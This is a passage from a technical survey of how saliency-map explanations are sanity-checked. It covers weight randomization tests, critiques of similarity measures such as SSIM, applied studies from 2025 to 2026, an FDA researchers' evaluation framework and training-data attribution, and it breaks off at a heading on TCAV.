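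The 2023 paper on meta-evaluation introduced MetaQuantus, a framework that checks whether a metric behaves consistently. If the experimenter adds so little noise to the images or the weights that the network's predictions stay the same, the metric's scores should stay about the same too. If the noise is strong enough to disrupt the predictions, the scores should change. MetaQuantus tests each requirement on both the scores and the resulting ranking of methods. This gives four numbers, whose average ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 being the best.

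In their 2024 paper, Hedström and colleagues applied MetaQuantus to the three versions of the weight test. They used four combinations of network and dataset and four groups of attribution methods, giving 16 comparisons. The efficient variant scored highest in nine of these, the smooth variant in seven and the original in none, though the original beat one of the two variants in half of the comparisons. Many of the differences were tiny. For one group of methods on VGG-16, the three scores were 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650.

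The versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, so none is very reliable by this standard. The same research group developed both the standard and the versions, and the standard covers only part of what a user needs to know. MetaQuantus can identify a metric that behaves erratically, but, as its developers pointed out, it can't establish that a metric measures what it is supposed to, because that would require knowing the correct explanations.

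## Objections that changed how a pass or a fail is read, 2021 to 2024

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, Yona and Greenfeld questioned "the current consensus" that some saliency methods are unsuitable for explaining models. Much of that consensus came from the 2018 tests. Between 2021 and 2024, critics found several reasons why a faithful method's maps might stay similar after randomization, and why a useless method's maps might change. They disagreed with how much people had concluded from a pass or a fail, but none disputed that an explanation should depend on the model it explains.

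### Images with only one thing to find

An MNIST image contains a single digit on a black background. A trained network has to use the digit, so a correct map highlights it. But an untrained network also responds to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld argued that a faithful method could therefore produce similar maps for both networks. They suspected a similar problem with ImageNet, whose photographs often show one centered object.

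They described the problem with a causal graph. The task $T$ determines what a trained network learns and also which images $X$ people test it on. The map $S$ depends on the image and on whether the model $M$ is trained or random. The graph therefore contains an indirect route from the model to the map, through the task and the image, which statisticians call a back-door path. To remove its influence, Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps separately for each task and averaged the differences:

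$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test is the special case that includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld's term "confounding" is arguably too strong, because the 2018 test compared maps for the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the back-door path. Their formula is still useful because the effect of training on a map can vary from task to task, and a test on one task may miss it.

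In their first experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell the altered images from the intact ones. On an intact digit, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random network. They accepted the 2018 finding that this difference is close to zero for a network trained to name digits.

In two further experiments, they knew which part of the image the map should highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In the other experiment, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side and trained ResNet-18 to name the object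 from one group of classes and ignore the other group. In the example shown, both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso that determined the label. For a random network, and for one not retrained on pairs, the positive scores covered both photographs.

These results show that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on training, but the evidence consists of a few pictures and covers only two methods. Yona and Greenfeld also compared whole networks and did not test the higher layers separately. The maps may therefore have differed because training on a new task changed the lower layers, to which Guided Backpropagation is sensitive.

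The original results also partly counter this objection, because the plain gradient's maps changed on the same images that Guided Backpropagation failed on. The choice of task therefore can't be the whole explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had acknowledged that random networks can form useful representations of images. Even if that explains why the maps are similar, maps that look the same for a trained and an untrained network are a poor debugging tool for that task.

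Yona and Greenfeld changed what a failure means for other tasks. Chaszczewicz accepted their argument and wrote that a failed weight test shows that, for some combinations of method, network and task, the method can produce something that looks like an explanation without depending on what the network learned. The failure doesn't show that the method is generally insensitive to the weights.

### Results that change with the data and the network

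The type of data also matters. Kokhlikyan and colleagues had found that after randomization, Integrated Gradients kept the shape of the image on an Inception network, while its scores for words changed on BERT, a language model. This contrast depends partly on the measure, because they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text, and Spearman's rank correlation fell to around zero in both cases.

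They recommended that users compare maps with and without the input multiplier. The comparison is easy and shows how much of a map comes from the input image. It is also a better response to a poor SSIM score than abandoning Integrated Gradients, since the gradients may have changed completely.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that find several objects in an image and draw a box around each one. They used Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They judged by eye how the maps for 15 images changed after randomization, using six criteria. These included whether the randomized network's map looked like the output of an edge detector and whether its texture had changed.

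Padmanabhan and colleagues scored two versions of Guided Backpropagation and two of Integrated Gradients on several detectors, with 7 as the best score. All four methods scored 7 for EfficientDet-D0 and 5 for SSD. For Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. The researchers concluded that the result depends more on the model than on the attribution method.

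EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and computes the ordinary gradient. Its good score there is no reason to trust it on a network with ReLUs. With Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. This pattern kept SSIM high even when it shifted across the image, so the high score was partly due to an artifact.

The study is less convincing as a ranking of detectors. Padmanabhan and colleagues wrote in one passage that every method passed the weight test, but in another that Faster R-CNN failed. They also concluded that only EfficientDet-D0 passed both the weight and label tests, although the label test they described used SSD, and no method failed it. They called EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable detector, but its noisy maps after randomization only show that the maps depend on the weights. The study does establish that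 a pass or a fail on one network may not hold for another.

### Why noise gets a good score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) compared the weight test with an occlusion test, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). For the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 regions of each photograph that scored highest in its saliency map and measured how far the network's confidence fell.

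On the occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but they did worse than those methods on the weight test when it was scored with SSIM.

Binder and colleagues traced part of this disagreement to SSIM. For two maps $A$ and $B$, its formula includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

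where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero and the SSIM score is very low. The weight test treats that as an excellent result. If two maps share some structure, perhaps because both networks respond to the same bird, their covariance is positive and their score is worse.

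Deep ReLU networks have noisy gradients, which helps the plain gradient and related methods score better on the weight test. Binder and colleagues concluded that the score can't separate the effect of randomization from the noise a method produces anyway. They warned that tuning a method to do well on the test may favor noisier maps.

The occlusion results are weaker evidence that Guided Backpropagation is faithful. Blurring removes edges and fine texture, which Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight, so the method may do well on this test for the same reason it did badly in 2018. Binder and colleagues conceded the usual problems with altering images but still saw an advantage in testing the trained network people use rather than a randomized one.

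All six researchers except Weber had co-written the paper that introduced LRP, and Sixt and colleagues had reported that common versions of LRP failed the weight test. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to want occlusion experiments from independent researchers, but it doesn't affect the mathematical point about noise.

### Why a faithful map may stay similar

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder and colleagues wrote the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the lower layers and $g$ the randomized ones. If $\phi$ ignores part of an image, $g$ receives no information about that part. A faithful map should score that part near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar.

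They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest with five random seeds. In the LRP maps, the outline of a fish and the fingers around it remained visible, and a lake and some grass were still marked as unimportant.

Strong activations can also survive randomization. The preprint by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) includes a theorem about a single unit that receives two groups of positive inputs. Every input in the strong group, which has $n_L$ members, is at least $K$ times as large as any input in the weak group, which has $n_S$ members. Suppose the unit's weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive. The theorem then implies that the probability of the weak group contributing at least as much is no higher than

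$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. If the weak group has 100 times as many members, it rises to 25%. Regions that strongly activate the trained lower layers will therefore often dominate the output even after randomization. They will often also dominate the maps produced by methods such as gradient times input, which give larger scores to larger contributions. The theorem covers only one unit, and the evidence that whole networks behave this way comes from experiments.

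Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, can have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed. The network itself had changed little, so the maps should have stayed similar. This argument applies mainly to randomizing single layers, because the cascade begins with the output layer and scrambles the class scores at the first step.

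These mechanisms explain why a faithful map might stay fairly similar after randomization, but they don't explain all of the earlier failures. Sixt and colleagues had found that some methods gave almost the same map for two different classes even on the unmodified trained network, so randomization can't have caused that problem.

Binder and colleagues recommended using the weight test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all. They advised against using the similarity score to compare methods that pass, and against making the test the main criterion for choosing or discarding a method.

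A yes-or-no test still needs a threshold. One way to set it is to estimate how similar two maps would be if they shared only the image, as Sundararajan and Taly had done for Integrated Gradients on MNIST.

### Scaling, layer order and similarity measures

Hedström and colleagues collected the criticisms in 2024, before proposing smooth and efficient variants of the test. They grouped the flaws under preprocessing, layer order and similarity measures, and noted separately that the model and the task can affect the result.

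Preprocessing includes taking absolute values, which discards the signs, and rescaling each map. Adebayo and colleagues had rescaled their maps to between −1 and 1. Hedström and colleagues objected that a map's most extreme scores vary almost arbitrarily between methods, so a few unusual pixels can affect the comparison. Like Binder and colleagues before them, they suggested dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score instead. The choice of rescaling affects SSIM but not a signed rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores.

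Either kind of rescaling hides changes in the overall size of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly had noticed that the scores from Integrated Gradients added up to nearly zero after randomization, because the network's score for the original class had collapsed. A rescaled heat map can't show this. Adebayo and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that properties like overall size don't affect how people perceive the heat map. That reply is fair if the test is meant to evaluate heat maps, but not if it is meant to evaluate the underlying scores.

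When randomization starts at the output, the lower layers keep supplying the same features, as Binder and colleagues had described. Hedström and colleagues therefore preferred to start at the input, or to compare maps only after randomizing the whole network. The serious drawback of both options is that randomizing the lower layers disrupts everything above them, so Guided Backpropagation's map changes too. Someone who used only these versions could miss that the method is insensitive to the higher layers.

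Hedström and colleagues repeated Binder and colleagues' point that the problem with SSIM extends to other similarity measures, including Spearman's rank correlation. Unrelated noise can also bring Spearman's correlation close to zero, so switching from SSIM to a rank correlation doesn't stop noisy methods from getting good scores.

They also wrote that, in the original test, a faster drop in similarity counts as a sign of greater faithfulness. Adebayo and colleagues had not proposed ranking methods by how quickly the maps changed, so the criticism applies more to later software that labels lower scores as better.

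### What still counts against a method

If a saliency map truly doesn't change when the weights do, it can't help anyone find a fault in those weights. The objections don't refute this argument, but they do mean that a high similarity score needs investigation, because it could also come from the input multiplier, an artifact such as a checkerboard, or an object that both networks respond to. Researchers can check these possibilities by removing the multiplier, looking at the maps, and testing the method on a task where the correct region is known.

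Nie and colleagues had explained mathematically why Guided Backpropagation's maps partly reproduce the image, so the case against the method doesn't depend on a similarity score alone. Yona and Greenfeld's results are compatible with that explanation, because training can change which parts of the image the lower layers let through.

Rankings by degree of change have much less support, since the method with the lower similarity score may just be noisier.

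### How papers from 2025 and 2026 use the test

Some recent papers still treat a large change in the maps after randomization as evidence that a method is good. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) followed the 2018 procedure, found low correlations between the maps before and after randomization, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low correlations show only that the maps depend on the weights, since random noise could produce equally low ones.

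*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used Quantus to randomize a network's layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. It described a complete change in the map as desirable, and reported that the maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomized in both the top-down and bottom-up tests. Binder and colleagues had argued that a faithful map may keep some structure under top-down randomization, so a complete change is not necessarily better than a partial one.

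Other papers have adopted part of the correction. *Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, on the grounds that features of the input can survive randomization and keep similarity scores high. That problem also affects other similarity measures, and the paper still used a rank correlation of absolute values, although Binder and colleagues had warned that ignoring the signs makes the problem worse.

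In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) left the weight test out of their main comparison of methods on VGG-16, which they based on faithfulness, localization and robustness. Guided Backpropagation was one of their stronger baselines, scoring 0.63 on a localization measure compared with 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, though they had chosen the layer for Guided Backpropagation to improve its results. Leaving out the weight test avoids a misleading ranking, but readers of the comparison also won't learn about Guided Backpropagation's known weakness.

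Sarpong and Commey published a table of passes and failures based largely on the 2018 paper, and noted that results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset. The table doesn't rank methods by degree of change, but it lists Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as plain passes on both tests, which hides the disagreement between their signed scores and their heat maps.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows most clearly that a pass or a fail can depend on the similarity measure. It describes an image classifier with a built-in map of the patches it relies on. After full randomization, the map's cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the rank correlation was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

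Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive scores. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though they rank the patches in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* concluded that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for such maps and reported the other measures alongside it.

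## What authors, reviewers and regulators ask for, 2023 to 2026

By 2026, some authors routinely ran the weight test, and researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had included it in a proposed framework for medical devices, but it was not generally required. A 2026 review of how researchers evaluate saliency maps in three-dimensional medical imaging found that most studies did not measure the quality of their maps.

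### A section called "Sanity Check"

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* is an example of how the test appears in a paper about a new model. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and mixes information between them in every layer, which makes it hard to tell what each patch contributed. The paper introduces the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which restricts this mixing. Each patch $p$ adds its own vector $u_p$ to the final representation, so the score for a class is a sum over patches, and the saliency map simply displays the terms of that sum:

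$$S_c = \sum_p w_c \cdot u_p, \qquad M_p = w_c \cdot u_p$$

Here $w_c$ contains the classifier's weights for class $c$. The researchers first compared HiT's maps with Grad-CAM's using an insertion test, which adds regions back to a blank image in the order the map ranks them and measures how quickly the class probability rises. On ImageNet, HiT's maps scored 0.57 and Grad-CAM's 0.49. A short section titled "Sanity Check" follows some example images and an analysis of the layers, and it contains two correlation curves and a few maps from randomized networks.

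HiT's maps were almost certain to change, because HiT calculates them directly from $w_c$. Replacing those weights with random numbers changes both the class score and the map. The test could still have caught a programming error, like the one in the 2018 code for Guided Backpropagation. It would have been more informative for the Grad-CAM maps in the comparison, because those are not an exact breakdown of the score, but the researchers reported results only for HiT's maps.

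One paper can't show how common such sections are. Nauta and colleagues' count of papers that used weight randomization ended in 2020, and measuring the growth since then would require a similar count of recent papers.

There is even less evidence about reviewers. By 2019, an anonymous reviewer had encouraged Sixt and colleagues to report sanity checks, but one request doesn't show that reviewers routinely mark papers down for omitting them. A shared standard would make such requests easier to predict. Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) that the field lacks one, and that results are hard to compare because studies use different metrics.

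### Three applied studies from 2026

Three studies published in 2026 show how differently researchers carry out the test when their main interest is a practical problem.

In *AgroXAI*, Kumar and Balaji (2026) trained a network to recognize seven plant species and tell whether a leaf was diseased. They tested Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on 30 images by randomizing different parts of the network, starting each time from a fresh copy of the trained one. The average correlation with the original maps was 0.107 after randomizing the classification head, 0.379 after randomizing the last stage, and 0.132 after randomizing the last two stages. Kumar and Balaji pointed out that the correlations do not fall steadily, so they don't show that the maps get worse as the randomization goes deeper.

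Grad-CAM++ maps made before and after part of the network was reset had a correlation of 0.379, and it is hard to say whether that is high. When Kumar and Balaji slightly changed the photographs instead of the network, the maps had a much higher average correlation with the originals, 0.974. But Grad-CAM++ and SHAP maps for the intact network had a correlation of only 0.305. By this rough comparison, resetting part of the network changed the Grad-CAM++ maps less than switching to SHAP did.

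Kumar and Balaji also tested their maps against a random baseline. They averaged the maps from Grad-CAM++, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, and blanked out the 20% of leaf pixels that the combined map ranked highest. The network's confidence fell by 0.251 on average, compared with 0.226 when random leaf pixels were blanked out, and the difference was not statistically significant. The weight test covered only one of the three methods in the combined map, but the two results suggest that a map can depend on the weights and still be little better than chance at finding the pixels that matter.

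In *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (2026), Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues applied cascading randomization to three networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared Grad-CAM maps on four X-rays per network, two normal and two with pneumonia, and said the test was too computationally demanding to run on more. SSIM was between 0.09 and 0.48 for VGG-19 and between 0.05 and 0.43 for MobileNet-V2. For ResNet-50, it fell from around 0.5 to below 0.15 as randomization moved down the network. They concluded that Grad-CAM had passed the test.

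Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, tested six networks that classify photographs of cattle as healthy or as showing one of the two diseases. They made saliency maps with Grad-CAM for the three convolutional networks and by multiplying gradients by activations for the three transformers. Unlike the other two teams, they also worked out how similar the maps should be if nothing important had changed, and how similar they might be if the original explanation had been lost.

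| | Plant disease | Childhood pneumonia | Cattle disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks tested | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Images | 30 | 4 per network | 24 for the head, 12 for the cascade |
| Parts randomized | Head, last stage, last two stages, each separately | Selected convolutional layers, from the top down | Head alone, then the rest of the network from the top down |
| Similarity to the original maps | Correlation of 0.11 to 0.38 | SSIM of 0.05 to about 0.5 | Correlation of 0.03 to 0.19 with a random head |
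| Reference values | None | None | A ceiling and a floor |

### Whose training the test detects

All three teams started from networks that others had already trained on large image collections. This affects what the weight randomization test can show, because much of what the weights contain is unrelated to the new task.

Ouerhani and colleagues described the test as a check that the maps respond to weights updated during training. But they had frozen VGG-19's convolutional layers, which kept their ImageNet weights, so only the new classification layers learned about pneumonia from the X-rays. The test randomized the convolutional layers. The drop in SSIM for VGG-19 therefore shows that the maps depend on filters learned from everyday photographs, but not whether they also depend on what the network learned from X-rays.

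Valerio and Ticona also froze their networks and trained only a linear layer, the head, on top of each. But they randomized the head separately, so this part of their test replaced exactly the weights trained on photographs of cattle.

The most accurate system in the pneumonia study selects features from VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 and passes them to a support vector machine, which makes the diagnosis. The Grad-CAM maps explain the original networks one at a time, so even a perfect result on the weight test would not show that the maps explain the final system's diagnosis.

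### What four X-rays can establish

Testing four X-rays will almost certainly reveal a severe failure, in which a method's maps barely change for almost any image. This happened with Guided Backpropagation when the higher layers were randomized. A single map that clearly changes also proves that the method depends at least partly on the weights.

Four images say much less about how often a method fails. Suppose that its maps stay nearly the same for a share $p$ of all images. The probability of seeing no such failure in $n$ randomly chosen images is

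$$(1-p)^n$$

If the method fails on half of all images, a test on four images will miss the problem about 6% of the time. Finding no failures in four images is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 53%. That upper limit falls to 22% with 12 images, 12% with 24 and about 10% with 30. These figures assume a random sample, but Ouerhani and colleagues had already chosen these X-rays for their Grad-CAM figure, and the networks had classified all of them correctly.

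Even a larger sample would not settle what counts as a failure. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth patches, often near the middle of the image, so two unrelated maps may overlap. Without knowing how high SSIM would be for unrelated maps, a reader can't tell whether 0.48 means that nearly all of the original explanation is gone or that a good part of it remains. Ouerhani and colleagues compared their scores only with the values near 1 for Guided Backpropagation. That comparison shows that their maps changed more than those of a method known to fail, but not whether they changed enough to pass.

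### A ceiling and a floor

Valerio and Ticona trained 25 heads for each network, with different random seeds and different parts of the data. To get a ceiling, they divided the heads into two halves and compared the two halves' maps. Both halves had learned the same task from similar data, so any difference between their maps was ordinary variation. The correlations were between 0.950 and 0.983. To get a floor, they compared each map with the map of a different image of the same class. This measures how similar two maps are merely because photographs of that class tend to have a similar layout.

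With both values, a correlation becomes much easier to interpret. Let $r$ be the correlation after randomization. Its position between the floor and the ceiling is

$$s = \frac{r - r_{\text{floor}}}{r_{\text{ceiling}} - r_{\text{floor}}}$$

Valerio and Ticona did not calculate this number, but made-up values show why the two references matter. Suppose that $r$ is 0.40. With a ceiling of 0.96 and a floor of 0.35, $s$ is 0.08, so the randomized network's map is hardly closer to the original than a map of another animal. If the floor is 0.05, $s$ rises to 0.38, and some of the original explanation may have survived. If the ceiling also drops to 0.45, $s$ is 0.88. In that case, maps vary so much between equally well-trained heads that randomization has made little further difference.

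In the actual experiment, randomizing the head lowered the correlation to between 0.025 and 0.191, which was below the floor for two of the six networks. Randomizing only the last block had a similar effect, with correlations between −0.070 and 0.105. One network, EfficientNetV2-M, produced an empty map for 8 of the 12 images during the cascade. Valerio and Ticona left its result for the full cascade undefined, which is more careful than counting an empty map as a pass.

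They also tested LeGrad, another gradient-based method for transformers. After they randomized the last block, its maps still had correlations of 0.938 to 0.958 with the originals, close to the ceiling, even though the predicted class had changed for 4 to 8 of the 12 images, depending on the network. Binder and colleagues had argued that a map should stay similar if randomizing one layer barely affects the network's output, but that defense is weak when so many predictions have changed. LeGrad's maps no longer resembled the originals once the whole network was randomized.

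Because of this result, Valerio and Ticona did not use LeGrad for the maps in their paper. Most of the applied literature lacks such direct evidence that the test influenced a choice of method. Valerio and Ticona also called passing the test "a weak guarantee" and noted that no veterinary specialist had checked whether the maps they kept highlighted signs of disease.

Their other results show why that caution was necessary. A simple classifier, given each photograph only as a grid of 16 colored blocks, too coarse to show a blister, still recognized 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases. Photographs of that disease were often close-ups of a mouth held open, so the classifier could recognize them by their layout. The networks may have used the same shortcut, and Valerio and Ticona said they could not tell from their maps whether this had happened.

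The 25 heads share one frozen network, so the ceiling includes variation from training the heads but not from training the network. Training separate networks from scratch would probably have lowered the ceiling. The floor compares different images, so it doesn't account for resemblance that comes from explaining the same image twice, and a faithful method could stay above it. A result near the ceiling is therefore a clear warning and one near the floor is a clear sign of change, but a result in the middle needs interpretation.

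### How often researchers evaluate their explanations

The three applied studies are not typical. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies published between 2018 and 2026 on scans such as MRI and CT. Only four (12.5%) measured the quality of their explanations. The other 28 mainly inspected the maps by eye or compared them with known anatomy, or did not evaluate them separately.

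None of the measures described for those four studies involves a randomized network. One study measured whether the maps matched marked regions, and two altered parts of the scan and observed how the prediction changed. The fourth checked whether the scores in each map added up to the class score, a property similar to completeness.

The sample is small, and Bhati and colleagues acknowledged that they did not keep a complete record of their searches, so others can't fully reproduce the selection. The percentage also may not apply to other fields. Still, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), who selected a much larger set of about 409 brain imaging studies for *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, wrote similarly that researchers in the field often choose explanation methods without considering the methods' known weaknesses.

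Tests with people also appear to be rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported testing an explanation method with people.

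This figure is almost certainly too low, because many authors don't mention a user study in the abstract. Suh and colleagues argued that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the true share would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' figure, 22%, is much higher, but they read the full papers and covered only major conferences. The two results are compatible if researchers who publish at those conferences test their methods with people more often than others do.

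Suh and colleagues also compared what authors cite with what they do. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a well-known 2017 article by Miller and others that criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the eleven included one, about the same proportion as in the whole group. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that authors can cite a criticism without changing their methods. The same may be true of authors who cite the 2018 sanity checks.

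### The framework from FDA researchers

In *Evaluating Explainability*, four FDA researchers (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for assessing explanations in AI-based medical imaging devices, drawing partly on Quantus. Consistency is whether similar images get similar explanations. Plausibility is measured as agreement with what experts have marked. Fidelity is another word for faithfulness. Usefulness is whether an explanation helps a clinician perform a task, which only a study with medical professionals can show.

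Lago and colleagues included weight randomization among the ways to assess the fidelity criterion. They described it as a well-known approach and cited the 2018 paper, but they also listed deletion tests and comparisons with a model whose reasoning is already known, so a manufacturer could assess fidelity without randomizing weights. Placing the test under fidelity makes its purpose clearer than it is in Quantus.

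Lago and colleagues demonstrated the framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion, using a network trained to detect lesions. They compared two relatives of Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the prediction. Eigen CAM finds the dominant pattern in one layer's feature maps. Ablation CAM's maps changed more than Eigen CAM's when the researchers randomized layers or masked the highlighted region, and they concluded that Ablation CAM had higher fidelity.

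That conclusion is plausible, but a larger change may only reflect noisier maps, as Binder and colleagues had warned. A stronger reason to distrust Eigen CAM is that it uses only the feature maps, so replacing the weights in later layers cannot change its map.

The proposed order of evaluation is also questionable. Lago and colleagues recommended checking consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and starting studies with clinicians only after a method has passed all three. This saves clinicians' time but could reject the most valuable explanations early. If a network recognizes sick patients from information printed in the background of a scan, a faithful map will fail the plausibility check. Lago and colleagues used almost the same example to explain why plausibility and fidelity should be assessed independently, which doesn't fit well with requiring a method to pass one before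 testing the other.

Lago and colleagues set no pass mark for any criterion in the framework, leaving thresholds to be justified for each device and task. The article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy. The framework shows that some researchers at a regulator consider weight randomization reasonable, but it doesn't require manufacturers to run the test.

European law is also general on this point. According to Seth and Sankarapu, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable, and companies will struggle to show that they comply until there are agreed metrics. They included randomization among six families of metrics that could contribute to a standard, but described its purpose as keeping explanations stable under small disturbances, which is the purpose of a robustness test. A standard based on their description could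 reward a method for the insensitivity that Adebayo and colleagues designed the test to detect.

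## Randomized controls for probes, attention weights and training-data attribution

Besides saliency maps, researchers have compared several other tools for interpreting neural networks with random baselines. Training-data attribution scores how much each training example mattered to a prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept such as stripes. Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how much each word contributes to the result. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations.

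Only the test for training-data attribution clearly descends from the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues.

| Tool | What researchers randomize or replace | What a clear difference rules out | Link to the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data attribution | The network's weights | That the scores ignore the network | Direct descent |
| TCAV | The images that define the concept | That any set of images would give the same score | Parallel, with a shared co-author |
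| Attention weights | The attention weights themselves | That the network does just as well with any weights | Parallel |
| Probes | The labels the probe learns | That the probe merely memorized a label for each word | Parallel |
| Probes | The weights of the network being probed | That the network's training made no difference | Parallel |

### Training-data attribution

If a network classifies a photograph as a cat, training-data attribution might point to similar cats in the training set. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) applied the weight randomization test, which they credited to Adebayo and colleagues, to 14 ways of scoring training examples for this purpose. For each test example, they scored all the training examples with a trained network and again with a randomly initialized one, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between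 the two sets of scores.

Seven of the 14 methods failed the randomization test. Three were baselines that compare the raw inputs without using the network, so their correlation is always 1. The other four compare activations inside the network. Their correlations were close to zero on photographs and news articles, but Hanawa and colleagues counted them as failures because the correlations were above 0.7 on MNIST and a dataset of vehicles. This may be too strict, because digits that look alike probably remain close together even in a random network.

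The seven methods that passed the randomization test performed very differently on a second test, in which Hanawa and colleagues checked how often the top-scoring training example belonged to the class the network had predicted. The average was 99.6% for the cosine similarity of gradients, 37% for influence functions and 23% for a related method called the Fisher kernel. Cosine similarity across all the hidden layers, which had failed the randomization test, reached 87%. The second test measures plausibility, so a low score doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful, but few people would accept an example from a different class as the reason for a prediction.

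The weaker methods have trouble because they use dot products, which grow with the length of the gradient. Suppose the test example has the gradient (1, 0), and two training examples have the gradients (1, 0) and (5, 20). The dot products are 1 and 5, so the second training example ranks higher, even though its gradient points mostly in another direction. The cosine similarities are 1 and 0.24, which reverses the order. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training examples with very long gradients repeatedly ranked highest, whatever the test image showed. Randomizing the weights doesn't expose this fault, because a different set of examples can rank highest in the random network.

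Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) built the test into *quanda*, a toolkit for evaluating training-data attribution that they modeled partly on Quantus. Their model randomization metric averages the rank correlation over the test examples, and lower scores are better. They credited the metric to Hanawa and colleagues and the idea behind it to Adebayo and colleagues.

The *quanda* toolkit has made the model randomization test easier to run, but Bareeva and colleagues reported no results from the test. Their demonstration compared four attribution methods and a random baseline on other metrics, such as whether the methods could find mislabeled images. The package page uses model randomization as its coding example, but none of the seven ready-made benchmarks listed there covers it.

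Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that even untrained networks can give informative attribution scores. Using them could save a lot of computation when choosing data to train a large model. The finding also means that scores from a trained and an untrained network might be highly correlated because both contain useful information about the data.

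Whether such agreement is a problem depends on what the scores are for. A common measure of their quality, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether they predict what happens when someone retrains the network on different subsets $D_j$ of the data:

$$\text{LDS}(z) = \rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i \in D_j} \tau_i(z)\Big\}_j,\; \big\{f_{D_j}(z)\big\}_j\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i(z)$ is the score of training example $i$ for the test example $z$, $f_{D_j}(z)$ is the output of the network retrained on $D_j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. The measure concerns what networks of this kind usually learn from the data. Zhang and colleagues noted that it can't evaluate the scores for one specific trained network. An untrained network may therefore be good enough for choosing data, but investigating why a particular network made a mistake still requires scores that depend on that network's weights.

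The label randomization test seems to have spread less. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists its use only for feature attributions, the family that includes saliency maps. It adds that researchers could extend the test to any explanation whose similarity they can measure.

### Random concepts in TCAV

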